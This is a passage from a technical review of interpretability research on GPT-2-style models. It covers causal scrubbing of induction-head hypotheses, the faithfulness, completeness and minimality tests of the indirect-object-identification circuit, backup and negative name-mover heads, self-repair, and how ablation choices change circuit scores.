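| 1. The same positions, read through all the first-layer heads | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% | 0.180 |
| 2. The last three positions for queries and keys | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% | 0.173 |
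| 3. Four first-layer heads without restrictions | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% | 0.165 |
| 4. Three of those heads treated as attending only to the current token | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% | 0.167 |

Many first-layer heads attend partly to the current position, and each adds a transformed copy of the current token to the residual stream. The stream at "violet" therefore holds "violet" in several forms, and an induction head can learn to read them all. The textbook account includes only the original form, so the first refinement adds the others. This explained the values almost completely but left much of the queries and keys unexplained.

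The second refinement allows for longer matches. If a surname splits into three tokens, X A B, an induction head at a later A can use the fact that X came before A both times. The researchers tried several window sizes, and three positions (the current one and the two before it) was the smallest that captured nearly all of the effect.

The third refinement came from noticing that three first-layer heads, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, often attend to every earlier copy of the current token. At position 20, such a head would attend to both occurrences of "violet". The two have identical vectors in the first layer, so attending to both gives the same result as attending only to position 20. But the earlier tests had taken the attention weights from the other text, whose repeated words are in different places, so the weights were applied to unrelated tokens. The researchers therefore ran these three heads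 and the previous-token head on the real text with no restrictions, which raised the joint score to 91%.

They still preferred the fourth hypothesis, which scored 86%, because it specifies what three of the four heads do. The third hypothesis only identifies the four heads that matter, without restricting what they do. The fourth splits the output of each of the three heads into the output it would have if it attended only to the current token, plus a remainder, and takes the remainder from the other text. That replacement barely affected the queries, which is good evidence that the remainder contains little that they depend on. The fourth hypothesis also restores the earlier restrictions on the previous-token head, which accounts for the drop in the keys' score from 97% to 91%.

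Researchers can't make this choice from the score alone. The hypothesis that everything matters recovers 100% and explains nothing, so they have to weigh the score against how specific the hypothesis is, and *Causal Scrubbing* gives no formula for that. Losing five percentage points seems acceptable in exchange for a definite claim about three heads.

A further refinement, outside the main series, reached 89% by describing when the previous-token head behaves unusually. For example, in "I've", where the apostrophe is two tokens, the head skips it and attends from "ve" to "I". The head also behaves unusually after "a" or "an", and at a full stop or the word "to". The researchers labelled each position typical or atypical and borrowed attention weights only from texts with the same label at that position. They considered this hypothesis "clearly somewhat wrong", because the head does different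 things in different atypical cases, but it raised the score for the keys from 91% to 94%.

### Errors that cancel

These scores compare average losses, so a hypothesis that makes the model worse on some examples and better on others can look accurate. Scheurer and colleagues (2023), in *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, built small artificial models to show how this happens. One model adds up a list of numbers whose last entry is always −1 or 1, but mistakenly adds 2 to the total. Its average error is therefore 2. The false hypothesis is that the model ignores the last entry, so the test replaces that entry at random:

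| Replacement | Share of cases | Error |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 50% | 2 |
| 1 becomes −1 | 25% | 0 |
| −1 becomes 1 | 25% | 4 |

The average error is still 2, so the false hypothesis recovers 100% of the performance. Random labels would give an error of 6.0, so the model has some skill and the test's failure can't be explained by a useless model. Scheurer and colleagues note that cancellation is more likely when a model has a high loss, because the replacements then have more room to improve its answers by accident. They recommend looking at individual examples. Here the error changes by 2 in half the cases, which an average of absolute changes would reveal.

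The same problem affects tests of induction heads, because induction often predicts the wrong token. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an article that mentions the "Newport Folk" Festival and then the "Newport Jazz" Festival. At the second "Newport", the intact model predicts "Folk". Testing a hypothesis that omits part of the induction mechanism weakens this prediction and lowers the loss on "Jazz", which would count as a success in an average.

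Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, who also worked at Redwood, tested the induction account again on a model with the same architecture and the same head numbers. They used a measure in which such errors can't cancel:

$$1 - \frac{\text{average of } |L_{\text{hypothesis}} - L_{\text{intact}}|}{\text{average of } |L_{\text{ablated}} - L_{\text{intact}}|}$$

Here $L$ is the loss on a single token, and "ablated" means that the induction heads ran on another text. The simple account scored 28.2%. Reading the current token through the other first-layer heads raised the score to 48.6%, and matching on three tokens raised it to 55.2%. These scores cover all tokens, whereas Redwood's earlier ones cover only tokens that favour induction, so the difference between 28.2% and 35% doesn't measure how much the errors cancelled. But the simple account fails by both measures, and the same additions improve its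 score on both.

Looking at single tokens also showed that the hypothesis did worst on names and other words that had already appeared in the text. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues propose that head 1.5 does induction and also "parrots", which means that it raises the probability of words that have already appeared and tend to recur, whatever came before them. When they let the head's keys depend on the attended token itself, as parroting requires, the score rose to 73.5%.

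### Which claims about induction heads failed

Causal scrubbing refuted a claim about the mechanism behind induction heads, but the tests don't cast doubt on the heads' existence or usefulness. Heads 1.5 and 1.6 attend where induction heads should, and scrambling their input clearly raises the loss. *Some common confusion about induction heads* points out that researchers have defined these heads both as a mechanism in two-layer attention-only models and as a pattern of behaviour on repeated random tokens.

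Elhage and colleagues presented the two-head circuit as the minimal way to do induction and allowed for more complex versions. The Redwood team asked some researchers who worked on "In-context Learning and Induction Heads" to guess the textbook account's score, and their guesses were roughly right. Still, the result is evidence that the simple diagram doesn't fully describe these heads.

The first four refinements also keep the core of the account. An earlier layer records what came before each token, and the induction head matches this record against the current context and copies what followed. The refinements change only how many heads carry the information and how much context they compare. Parroting is a more serious departure because it needs no match. If Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues are right about it, part of what head 1.5 does isn't induction.

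It is less clear how far this applies to other models. Both studies used an architecture that supplies positions to the queries and keys but never adds them to the residual stream. A head therefore can't copy a token's position, which pointer arithmetic requires, so these experiments can't show whether GPT-2 uses that mechanism. Saanum (2025) found some evidence of longer matches in a larger model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. When several earlier positions could match, some of its induction heads use the tokens before the repeated one, while others attend more to the first or last matching position.

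### False hypotheses that pass

Like faithfulness, the share recovered can fall outside the range from 0 to 100%. A hypothesis that lowered the loss to 0.150, below the intact model's, would score 119%, and one that raised it to 0.220 would score −13%. A hypothesis gets undeserved credit for leaving out components that only hurt performance on the test examples, and Redwood Research warns that this boost can hide that it also left out something useful.

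A hypothesis can even supply right answers that the model doesn't have. The Redwood researchers imagine a model that is asked for a binary digit it can't work out. On easy questions, a right answer gains 2 points and a wrong one loses 1, so the model guesses. On hard questions, a right answer would gain 10 points and a wrong one would lose 20, so the model answers "I don't know", which scores 0. Half the questions are easy and half are hard, so the model averages 0.25 points per question.

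The false hypothesis is that the model guesses on easy questions and answers hard ones correctly. To test it, the experimenter replaces each question with another on which the hypothesis predicts the same answer. For a hard question, the predicted answer is the correct digit. Half the time the replacement is an easy question on which the model happens to guess that digit, which scores 10 points. The average on hard questions therefore rises from 0 to 5. On easy questions it falls from 0.5 to 0.25, because half of them now get "I don't know". Overall the model averages about 2.6 points, ten times its real score, even though the hypothesis is false. The induction tests mostly avoid this problem because they don't choose replacements by their answers.

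Some hypotheses pass causal scrubbing because they are too vague. Scheurer and colleagues tested a model that takes two positive numbers, x and y, and checks whether 1/x is less than 1/y. The hypothesis that it checks whether x is greater than y passed perfectly, because the two comparisons always agree. Causal scrubbing can still distinguish between two ways of computing the same thing if researchers can identify the steps of the computation and their hypothesis assigns each step to a component. It cannot distinguish between two features that always occur together in the data, however detailed the hypothesis is.

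In reply to *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, by Scheurer and colleagues, Buck Shlegeris, one of the method's developers, suggested treating the score as a check on one strong prediction of the hypothesis. False hypotheses can make true predictions, so a pass is limited evidence, but a clear failure is hard to reconcile with the hypothesis being true. On this view, the 35% is stronger evidence against the textbook account than the 86% is for its replacement. Shlegeris also proposed judging a hypothesis by the worst set of replacements it permits. A member of that group answered that this would avoid their examples of cancellation but might give less information about how wrong a hypothesis is.

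If part of a model's output is random interference between its components, a measure based on single examples penalises a hypothesis for failing to reproduce that noise. This is a reasonable argument for using averages in general, but in the induction model the errors on single examples weren't just noise. They clustered on repeated words, which led to the parroting hypothesis.

Intermediate scores are still hard to interpret. In *Causal Scrubbing*, the combined hypothesis for a model that checks whether brackets balance recovered 72%, where 0% meant the loss with randomly shuffled labels. For induction, 0% means the loss of a working model with only two heads disabled, which is a much stronger baseline, so the two percentages can't be ranked against each other. A few months after publication, Shlegeris wrote of such scores, "I don't really know what those numbers mean", and proposed testing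 explanations by whether they help with practical tasks, such as finding inputs that make the model fail.

Shlegeris later wrote that the results had helped persuade the Redwood team to give up interpretability research. He had come to think that nobody had produced a very faithful explanation of any model larger than a toy. Variengien reported that the IOI circuit had also done worse under causal scrubbing than in its original test. But another researcher replied to Shlegeris that published explanations of small networks trained on modular arithmetic had held up well when tested.

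## The IOI circuit and its three criteria

The original test of the IOI circuit was easier than causal scrubbing because it didn't restrict the information each head could pass on. Wang and colleagues left the circuit's 26 heads running at the positions where each seemed to matter, mean-ablated the other heads, and measured how well GPT-2 small could pick the right name. They also tested the circuit for completeness and minimality. It passed all but the hardest of these tests.

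### Tracing the circuit back from the output

Wang and colleagues started at the logits and worked backwards with a method they call path patching. When an experimenter replaces a head's whole output, a change in the answer could mean that the head writes to the logits itself, or that it steers another head that does. Path patching tests one route at a time. To find out whether a head affects a particular receiver, such as the logits or the query of a later head, the experimenter takes three steps:

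1. Run the model on an IOI sentence and on the same sentence with three unrelated names, and store every head's output from both runs.
2. Run the IOI sentence again, but take the head's output from the other sentence and hold every other head at its stored value. Record what the receiver gets.
3. Run the IOI sentence once more, give the receiver its recorded input, and let everything after it respond normally. Measure the logit difference.

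Because the other heads can't react in step 2, the change can reach the receiver only directly or through the MLP layers.

With the logits as the receiver, patching heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 lowered the logit difference sharply, while patching 10.7 and 11.10 raised it. Patching into the queries of 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 then led to four S-inhibition heads, where S stands for the subject, the person whose name occurs twice. Patching into the values of the S-inhibition heads led to duplicate-token and induction heads, and patching into the keys of the induction heads led to previous-token heads. This is the whole circuit, with positions from "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to":

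| Class | Heads | Active at | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | "went" | Record that "John" came just before |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Second "John" | Attend to the first "John" |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Second "John" | Attend to "went" |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | "to" | Steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | "to" | Copy "Mary" to the output |
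| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | "to" | Take over if the name movers fail |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | "to" | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |

These heads make up 1.1% of the model's combinations of head and position, but they can't do the task without the MLP layers, whose computation the circuit doesn't describe. Wang and colleagues left all the MLP layers running throughout. When they removed every MLP layer after the first from the full model, its logit difference fell to −1.1, meaning the wrong name got a higher logit than the right one.

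Tests outside the IOI task support some of the class names. On repeated random tokens, heads 2.2 and 4.11 attended to the previous token more than any other heads in the model, and 5.5 and 6.9 had two of the five highest prefix-matching scores. But head 0.10 didn't act as a duplicate-token head on random tokens, and 5.8 and 5.9 have blurry attention patterns even on IOI sentences. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem in the IOI circuit of another model, Pythia-160M. On 150 passages of ordinary text, a head that earlier researchers had labelled a previous-token head attended most to the previous token only 42% of the time.

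### One sentence through the circuit

The circuit handles the sentence about Mary and John in four steps:

1. At "went", the previous-token heads record that the token before was "John".
2. At the second "John", the duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John". The induction heads use the record from step 1 to find "went" and attend to that. Both groups write information about where the first "John" stands.
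3. At "to", the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John" and copy this information. It enters the queries of the name movers and makes them avoid "John".
4. The name movers, also at "to", attend to "Mary" and raise its logit.

Wang and colleagues checked the last step in two ways. They measured the name movers' attention and found that, on average, 59% of it went to the right name. They also computed what each name mover would write if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the five tokens whose logits the head raised most in more than 95% of cases, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

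Wang and colleagues proposed that the induction heads in this circuit supply a position signal, a pointer to the first "John". An induction head at the second "John" would normally raise the logit of "went", because "went" followed "John" before, but that wouldn't help predict a name due several words later. To test the proposal, they replaced the output of the induction heads and the duplicate-token heads with their output on sentences where the first "John" stood elsewhere. This reduced the logit difference by at least 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads did. Using output from sentences with a different repeated name in the same places had less than 8% of that effect. The two groups of heads therefore mainly pass on the position of the repeated name, with very little information about which name it is.

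The S-inhibition heads also carry a token signal, the identity of the repeated name. To separate the two signals, Wang and colleagues patched these heads with their output on altered sentences and measured the logit difference:

| Token signal | Original position signal | Inverted position signal |
|---|---|---|
| Original name | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Random name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| The two names swapped | 1.77 | −3.16 |

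Inverting the position signal points the name movers away from "Mary" and towards "John". The results come close to a simple sum,

$$\text{logit difference} \approx 2.31\,S_{\text{pos}} + 0.99\,S_{\text{tok}}$$

where each $S$ is 1 for the original signal and −1 for the inverted one, and $S_{\text{tok}}$ is 0 for a random name. Position therefore matters more than twice as much as identity. With both signals inverted, the model prefers John almost as strongly as it had preferred Mary, so these four heads carry nearly everything that decides between the names. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) supports this. Its search for the smallest set of heads at the last position that is sufficient for the task in GPT-2 small, at a threshold of 0.9, ended with three of the four S-inhibition heads. No pair of heads scored above 0.466.

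Wang and colleagues also looked for the pointer-arithmetic version of induction, in which an earlier head supplies a position to the induction head's query. Patching into those queries had no significant effect, so GPT-2 small seems to rely on K-composition on IOI sentences. They had good evidence for what information flows where in this part of the circuit, but they didn't work out how the induction heads encode the position signal. They also didn't have time to check the weights of these heads for copying and matching.

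### The three criteria

Let $F(C)$ be the average logit difference when a circuit $C$ runs with the heads outside it ablated, and let $F(M)$ be the figure for the full model. For a set of heads $K$, write $C \setminus K$ for the circuit without them. Wang and colleagues defined three scores:

$$\text{unfaithfulness} = |F(M) - F(C)|$$

$$\text{incompleteness of } C \text{ under } K = |F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

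$$\text{minimality of head } v \text{ given } K = |F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$$

A circuit is faithful if the first score is small. It is complete if the second is small for every $K$ inside the circuit. It is minimal if, for every head $v$, at least one $K$ makes the third score large.

"Interpretability in the Wild" describes a hypothetical model in which a circuit can be faithful but incomplete. The model has two identical sub-circuits, $C_1$ and $C_2$, joined by a logical OR. Suppose the logit difference is 4 if at least one sub-circuit works and 0 otherwise. If someone proposes $C_1$ as the whole circuit, its unfaithfulness is |4 − 4| = 0, because $C_1$ alone matches the full model. But its incompleteness is |0 − 4| = 4 when $K = C_1$, because removing $C_1$ leaves nothing in the proposed circuit, while $C_2$ still works in the full model.

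The correct circuit contains both $C_1$ and $C_2$. Removing a necessary head of $C_1$ from it changes nothing while $C_2$ is intact, but if $C_2$ has already been removed ($K = C_2$), removing the same head lowers the logit difference from 4 to 0.

Trying more choices of $K$ can only make completeness harder to pass and minimality easier, because one bad $K$ refutes completeness, while minimality requires only one good $K$ for each head. Faithfulness is the completeness test with nothing removed.

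### What passed and what failed

Wang and colleagues compared their circuit with a naive one that leaves out the backup heads, the negative heads and the three blurry ones, which makes it half the size:

| Test | Full circuit, 26 heads | Naive circuit, 13 heads |
|---|---|---|
| Gap from the model's 3.56 | 0.46 | 0.1 |
| Faithfulness as a percentage | 87% | 97% |
| Incompleteness, ten random sets | Small | Large for some sets |
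| Incompleteness, whole classes removed | Small | Large for some classes |
| Incompleteness, greedy search | Up to 3.09 | Similarly large |

The 87% is the circuit's logit difference divided by the model's. Later measurements of the same circuit showed that this figure depends on how researchers ablate and average.

The greedy search builds $K$ one head at a time. At each step, it draws a few heads at random from the circuit and adds the one that increases the score most. One resulting set contained two name movers, two induction heads and a previous-token head. The worst set produced a gap of 3.09, or 87% of the full model's logit difference. Removing those heads therefore affects the circuit and the model very differently, so the circuit fails the completeness criterion. Wang and colleagues acknowledged this but couldn't say what was missing, because the sets mixed heads from several classes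 and had no obvious interpretation.

The comparison with the naive circuit is a problem for the faithfulness criterion, because the smaller circuit comes closer to the model's score despite being a worse account of the model by the random and class tests. The effects of its omissions probably cancel out. Removing both negative heads from the full circuit raises the logit difference to 4.07, well above the intact model's 3.56, while leaving out helpful heads lowers it. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) reports a related effect, applying the same three criteria to a circuit for learning labels from examples. That circuit, with 189 heads, scored 0.89 compared with the intact model's 0.55, because the late heads outside it lower the score on balance.

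Both circuits fail the greedy search test about equally badly, so that test can't show that adding the backup and negative heads was an improvement. Only the tests that remove random sets of heads or whole classes of heads show that, and ten random sets is a small sample.

All 26 heads passed minimality, with effects of at least 1% of the model's logit difference. A few results, each with a different set $K$ already removed, show how much the effects vary:

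| Head | Before removing it | After removing it | Size of the change, as a share of 3.56 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, duplicate-token | 1.90 | 0.60 | 37% |
| 10.7, negative name mover | 3.13 | 4.07 | 26% |
| 8.10, S-inhibition | 1.01 | 0.24 | 22% |
| 9.6, name mover | 1.91 | 2.11 | 6% |
| 11.9, backup name mover | 0.45 | 0.41 | 1% |

The score ignores the direction of the change, which is reasonable for a negative head but stranger for head 9.6, a name mover. Removing 9.6 after the other two name movers made the circuit slightly better at the task, yet this counts as evidence under the test that the head belongs. Head 11.9 passes with a change of 0.04, and only after all the name movers and negative heads are removed. Wang and colleagues concluded that every head was relevant, but that some contribute little. A statistical test would be needed to determine whether an effect of 1% could be due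 to chance.

The removals also start from 2.62 for the complete circuit, although a gap of 0.46 implies 3.10. At 2.62, faithfulness would be 74%. The two figures may come from different drafts of the circuit, since an abstract by Wang and colleagues on the conference's website still lists 28 heads.

Minimality concerns only the heads this particular model uses, so a minimal circuit may have more heads than the task requires. Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, trained tiny models only on a symbolic version of the task, with six names and one fixed format. A single layer with two heads reached perfect accuracy. One head added up the evidence for both names, and the other contributed the difference between them, so the wrong name roughly cancelled out. Adhikari suggests that circuits in general-purpose models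 are more complex because the same heads have to serve many tasks. The two-head solution is not evidence against the 26-head circuit in GPT-2 small, which wasn't trained on this task alone.

### Backup name movers

To check for name movers they had missed, Wang and colleagues removed the three they had found all at once. The logit difference fell by only 5%, though they had expected the model to fail at the task. When they repeated the path patching with those heads removed, other heads had taken over the direct effect on the logits. They selected the eight strongest that weren't already in another class, using a 2% cut-off that they call arbitrary.

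The eight backup name movers behave differently from one another before the name movers are removed. Four resemble weak name movers. Two attend to both names equally and copy both, one favours the first "John", and one attends to the second "John" and lowers its logit. The term "backup name mover" therefore describes what these heads do after the removal, and it covers several mechanisms.

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, used their own IOI sentences to measure again how the backups take over from the name movers. Removing the three name movers lowered the logit difference from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When they removed the name movers but froze the backups at their original output, the logit difference fell by a further 0.57. The backups' response is therefore a cause of the model's resilience. This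 response grew gradually as they removed one, two and then three name movers.

They tested completeness for this one removal by comparing how far the score falls in the circuit and in the model. The two falls differed by 0.30 for the published circuit and by 0.47 for a version without the backups. Gong and colleagues also chose an alternative set of backups by ranking heads by how much more their ablation matters once the name movers are gone. Adding the top eight to the version without backups reduced the difference to 0.24. The published circuit was therefore somewhat incomplete even in its backups, which Wang and colleagues knew about and had included.

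Wang and colleagues guessed that the model developed backup components because of dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of the network and so rewards redundancy. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found the same behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model that Google DeepMind had trained without dropout. They ablated whole attention layers while the model completed 1,209 factual statements. Often one later attention layer increased its contribution, and later MLP layers that normally lowered the top answer's logit did so less. In the middle of the network, these responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The results show that models can develop self-repair without dropout. McGrath and colleagues say this disproves the dropout hypothesis, but dropout may still have encouraged self-repair in GPT-2.

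Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, offer another explanation of the IOI backups. They observed the backup heads moving names on more general text without any ablation. The backups also began to move names on IOI sentences when given the input that the name movers normally receive. They suggest that both kinds of head respond to a shared signal that a name needs moving, and that the name movers normally cancel this signal after they act. If so, the backups are ordinary name movers that come later in the model.

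### Negative name movers and copy suppression

Heads 10.7 and 11.10 lower the logit of the right answer. Wang and colleagues speculated that these heads make the model less confident, which reduces its loss when it is wrong. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, studied 10.7 on ordinary web text and found a more specific function. Given "All's fair in love and", earlier parts of the model predict "love", because it has just appeared. Head 10.7 attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which leaves more probability for "war". In the IOI sentence, the name movers predict "Mary", which also appears earlier, so the head lowers its logit too.

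The evidence for this account comes from the weights and from ablation. For 85% of the vocabulary, attending to a token puts it among the ten whose logits the head lowers most. For 96%, predicting a token makes the head attend most strongly to that same token. McDougall and colleagues then removed everything the head does except copy suppression and compared the resulting change in the model's output distribution with the change from mean-ablating the head's direct effect. By this measure, copy suppression accounted for 76.9% of that effect. This result is stronger than finding the head's role in one task, because it holds across general text and explains the head's behaviour on IOI as a special case.

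It also explains part of the self-repair. If an experimenter removes the name movers, nothing predicts "Mary" strongly, so the negative heads have less to suppress. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of the self-repair on IOI to these two heads. That share comes from weaker suppression and doesn't require any backup head to become active. The backup heads, by contrast, attend more to the names when the name movers are removed, because the name movers' output normally reduces that attention.

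Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, take the idea of a brake further. They argue that deletion can't distinguish a component that switches on when another fails from one that constantly responds in proportion to it, because deletion measures only one level of damage. They instead varied the strength $\lambda$ of a component's signal, from 1 (normal) through 0 (neutral) to −1 (the signal for the opposite answer), and fitted a line to the contribution of each later component $r$:

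$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

A negative slope $\gamma_r$ means that the later component contributes more as the signal weakens. If the component instead switched on at some level of damage, its contribution would stay flat and then rise. Of the ten testable heads in the IOI circuit, seven followed the line, all with negative slopes, and three did not. This fits the gradual response that Gong and colleagues saw and suggests that much of the apparent repair is a relationship already present in the undamaged model.

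*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that adjacent layers partly undo each other when the model runs normally in five of seven model families, so such cancellation may be common. But GPT-2 was one of the two exceptions, so this pattern doesn't explain the IOI results.

### What self-repair does to ablation results

The name movers are the clearest example of important components that look unimportant when ablated. They produce most of the answer in the intact model, but removing them reduces the logit difference between the two names by only 5%. A small effect from ablation can mean either that a component does nothing or that other components largely compensate for its removal.

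Rushing and Nanda quantified this by comparing two measurements. A head's direct effect is what its output adds to the right token's logit without passing through any later component. If nothing compensated and no later component used the head's output, ablating the head would lower the logit by exactly that amount. The shortfall is the self-repair:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{direct effect}$$

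If a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Rushing and Nanda ablated single heads in several models on ordinary text and found self-repair in many late heads. The repair was usually partial and varied widely between tokens. For some tokens the model overcompensated, so ablating a helpful head improved the prediction.

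Part of this comes from LayerNorm, the rescaling step before the logits, which divides the residual stream by a measure of its length. Removing a head tends to shorten the vector, so the model divides by a smaller number and magnifies whatever remains, without any other component taking over the removed head's role. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this makes up for roughly 30% of a head's direct effect on average, but warn that the figure is only indicative. LayerNorm isn't the main cause on IOI, where the backups kept about 80% of the growth in their importance when Gong and colleagues held the rescaling fixed.

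Rushing and Nanda are not very worried that this damages circuit research. A researcher looking for a circuit only has to decide whether a head belongs, and a few heads matter so much more than the rest that they would still stand out at half their true effect. Rushing and Nanda accept that borderline heads may be misclassified. This defence is fair where repair is partial, but in IOI it is nearly total. A researcher who removed the three name movers together and looked only at the final score would have dismissed them. Wang and colleagues avoided that mistake because they had already used path patching to measure each head's direct effect on the logits.

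Backups are harder to find than the components they stand in for. Gong and colleagues proved that a perfectly dormant backup and an irrelevant head can get the same score on any measure that examines one head at a time in the intact model. On IOI, they measured how often a method ranked a true backup above another head, where guessing gives 50%. The best method that used only the intact model scored 67%, while their own ranking, made after removing the name movers, scored 94%. When they instead removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, their ranking scored only 40%, so it doesn't just pick out heads that react to any disturbance. Removing the name movers and backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate effects.

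Self-repair also makes it less clear which heads belong in a circuit. The backups contribute modestly when the model is intact, so a researcher who wants to know how GPT-2 small normally completes the sentence could leave most of them out. Completeness requires them because it compares the circuit and the model after heads have been ablated. Some of the gap that greedy search found may therefore come from heads that matter only after an ablation, such as weaker backups below the 2% cut-off. Nobody has shown that this accounts for the full 3.09, so the failure still counts against the claim that the circuit contains every head the model uses for the task.

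### Predicting the model's mistakes

Ablation isn't the only way to test the account. If the model finds the answer by discarding the name that occurs twice, a second mention of the recipient should confuse it. Wang and colleagues therefore put a short sentence about the recipient, such as "Mary had a good day", between the part that introduces the two names and the part about the gift. As a control, they used the same format with the extra mention given to John, so that any effect of the added sentence itself would show up there too:

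| Sentences | Logit difference | Wrong name preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary IOI sentences | 3.55 | 0.7% |
| Extra mention of the giver, John | 3.64 | 0.4% |
| Extra mention of the recipient, Mary | 1.23 | 23.4% |

Errors rose more than thirtyfold when the recipient's name was repeated but fell slightly when the giver's name was repeated. The longer text therefore did not cause the increase, and the result is good evidence that the model relies on detecting duplicates.

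This result is weaker evidence for the circuit, because the prediction follows from the three-step algorithm alone, whichever heads carry it out. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have thought of these sentences without knowing the circuit. The algorithm also doesn't predict the size of the effect. With both names repeated, it would discard both and leave no answer, yet the model still preferred the right name 76.6% of the time. Wang and colleagues noticed that the S-inhibition heads now attended to the second "Mary" as well as the second "John", a pattern that their analysis of ordinary IOI sentences doesn't cover.

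## Measuring the same IOI circuit in other ways

The IOI circuit's faithfulness score of 87% comes from one version of the test. Miller and colleagues kept the circuit fixed and varied the test. Some reasonable versions gave scores well above 100%, and others gave scores below 87%.

### Six choices behind one percentage

Anyone who tests a circuit by ablation has to make six choices, whether or not they report them:

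| Choice | Main options | Original IOI test |
|---|---|---|
| Granularity | Layers, heads, neurons, or a head's queries, keys and values separately | Heads |
| Component | Nodes, edges or whole paths | Nodes |
| Replacement value | Zero, mean, another input's value, or random noise | Mean over ABC sentences |
| Token positions | All, or only those the circuit specifies | Those specified |
| Direction | Start from the ordinary sentence and destroy information, or start from an altered one and restore it | Destroy |
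| Set | The circuit or its complement | Complement |

Miller and colleagues reviewed seven earlier studies, and no two made the same six choices.

The last two choices interact. To test whether a circuit is enough for the task, an experimenter can run the ordinary sentence and ablate everything outside the circuit, or run an altered sentence and restore the circuit's activations from the ordinary one. In the second test, heads outside the circuit can still carry information about Mary from the restored activations to the output, by routes that the proposed circuit doesn't include. The first test blocks those routes because those heads are ablated.

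### What happened to the 87%

Ablating individual connections, or edges, changed the score the most. Wang and colleagues proposed specific connections between the heads in their circuit but tested it by ablating whole heads, so every head they kept could still send its output to any later head. When Miller and colleagues also ablated the connections that Wang and colleagues had not proposed, the average score rose to nearly 150%.

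This result is awkward for the circuit, because an edge-level test at the specified positions most closely matches the original hypothesis. The isolated circuit prefers Mary to John about 1.5 times as strongly as the full model does, so the connections left out of the circuit must, on balance, weaken that preference. The links from the name movers to the negative name movers may be responsible, since the negative heads suppress a name more when earlier heads predict it.

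The other changes also moved the score consistently in one direction:

| Change to the test | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Resample from ABC sentences instead of averaging over them | Lower, though the difference was statistically significant only for nodes |
| Ablate at every position | Lower |
| Put the repeated name first ("When John and Mary went to the store, John …") | Higher |
| Average over more ABC sentences | Higher with each increase |
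| Compute a percentage for each prompt, then average | Higher |

The effect of the averaging set's size is surprising, because a larger set should only make the same average more precise. Miller and colleagues reproduced the 87% by averaging over only about four sentences. They suggest that such a small average is noisy and pushes the model towards particular wrong answers, whereas a large one just removes information. They also suspect that the small number was an accident, because the published code divides the requested number of sentences among all the templates, leaving only a few for each.

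Resampling has a similar effect. A circuit in another model, Pythia-2.8B, recalls which of three sports an athlete plays. When Miller and colleagues mean-ablated the whole model, it chose the right sport about a third of the time, as it would by guessing. When they instead resampled activations from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport, it was never right, because those activations pushed the model towards the other athlete's sport.

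But resampling isn't always the harsher test. *Circuit Condensation* (2026), which trains models to concentrate a behaviour in fewer connections, used resampling for all its main results. Under mean ablation, its circuits for completing Python documentation fell to zero accuracy in two models but still scored 0.92 in a third. The circuits that still worked when the ablation changed generally contained most of the model's graph. Small circuits are probably more sensitive because the experimenter replaces more of the model around them.

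### Percentages and averages

Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences first and then divided the circuit's average by the model's. Miller and colleagues consider it more natural to compute a percentage for each prompt and average those. Three invented prompts show how far the two can differ:

| Prompt | Full model | Circuit | Percentage recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 | 4.8 | 80% |
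| 2 | 4.0 | 3.3 | 82.5% |
| 3 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 200% |
| Average | 3.5 | 3.03 | 121% |

The ratio of the averages is 3.03/3.5, or 87%, while the average of the ratios is 121%. The difference comes from the third prompt. The circuit is closest to the model there in absolute terms, missing by only 0.5, but the percentage error is the largest because that 0.5 is divided by a small number.

The ratio of averages can also be misleading. Miller and colleagues imagine a model whose logit difference is 1 on about half the prompts and −1 on the rest, so its average is almost zero. If the circuit always gives 1, the ratio of averages can reach a billion, even though the ratio on every prompt is between −1 and 1. On IOI, the model's average is far enough from zero to avoid this problem, so the original formula is more stable than an average of percentages. Neither method can reveal errors that cancel across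 prompts.

The scores on individual prompts suggest that averaging cancels out a lot of error. Under a single method, the middle half of the scores spanned as much as 50 percentage points, and some prompts scored over 10,000%. The circuit therefore matches the model on average but not on many individual sentences.

### Causal scrubbing of the IOI circuit

Variengien, one of the circuit's discoverers, later tested it with causal scrubbing. He replaced activations outside the hypothesis with those from a sentence that had the same template but a different pair of names. In his first experiment, he left the MLP layers unrestricted, as in the original test, but let information travel only along the proposed connections between heads, treating queries, keys and values separately. The resulting logit difference was 1.85, or 50% of the model's.

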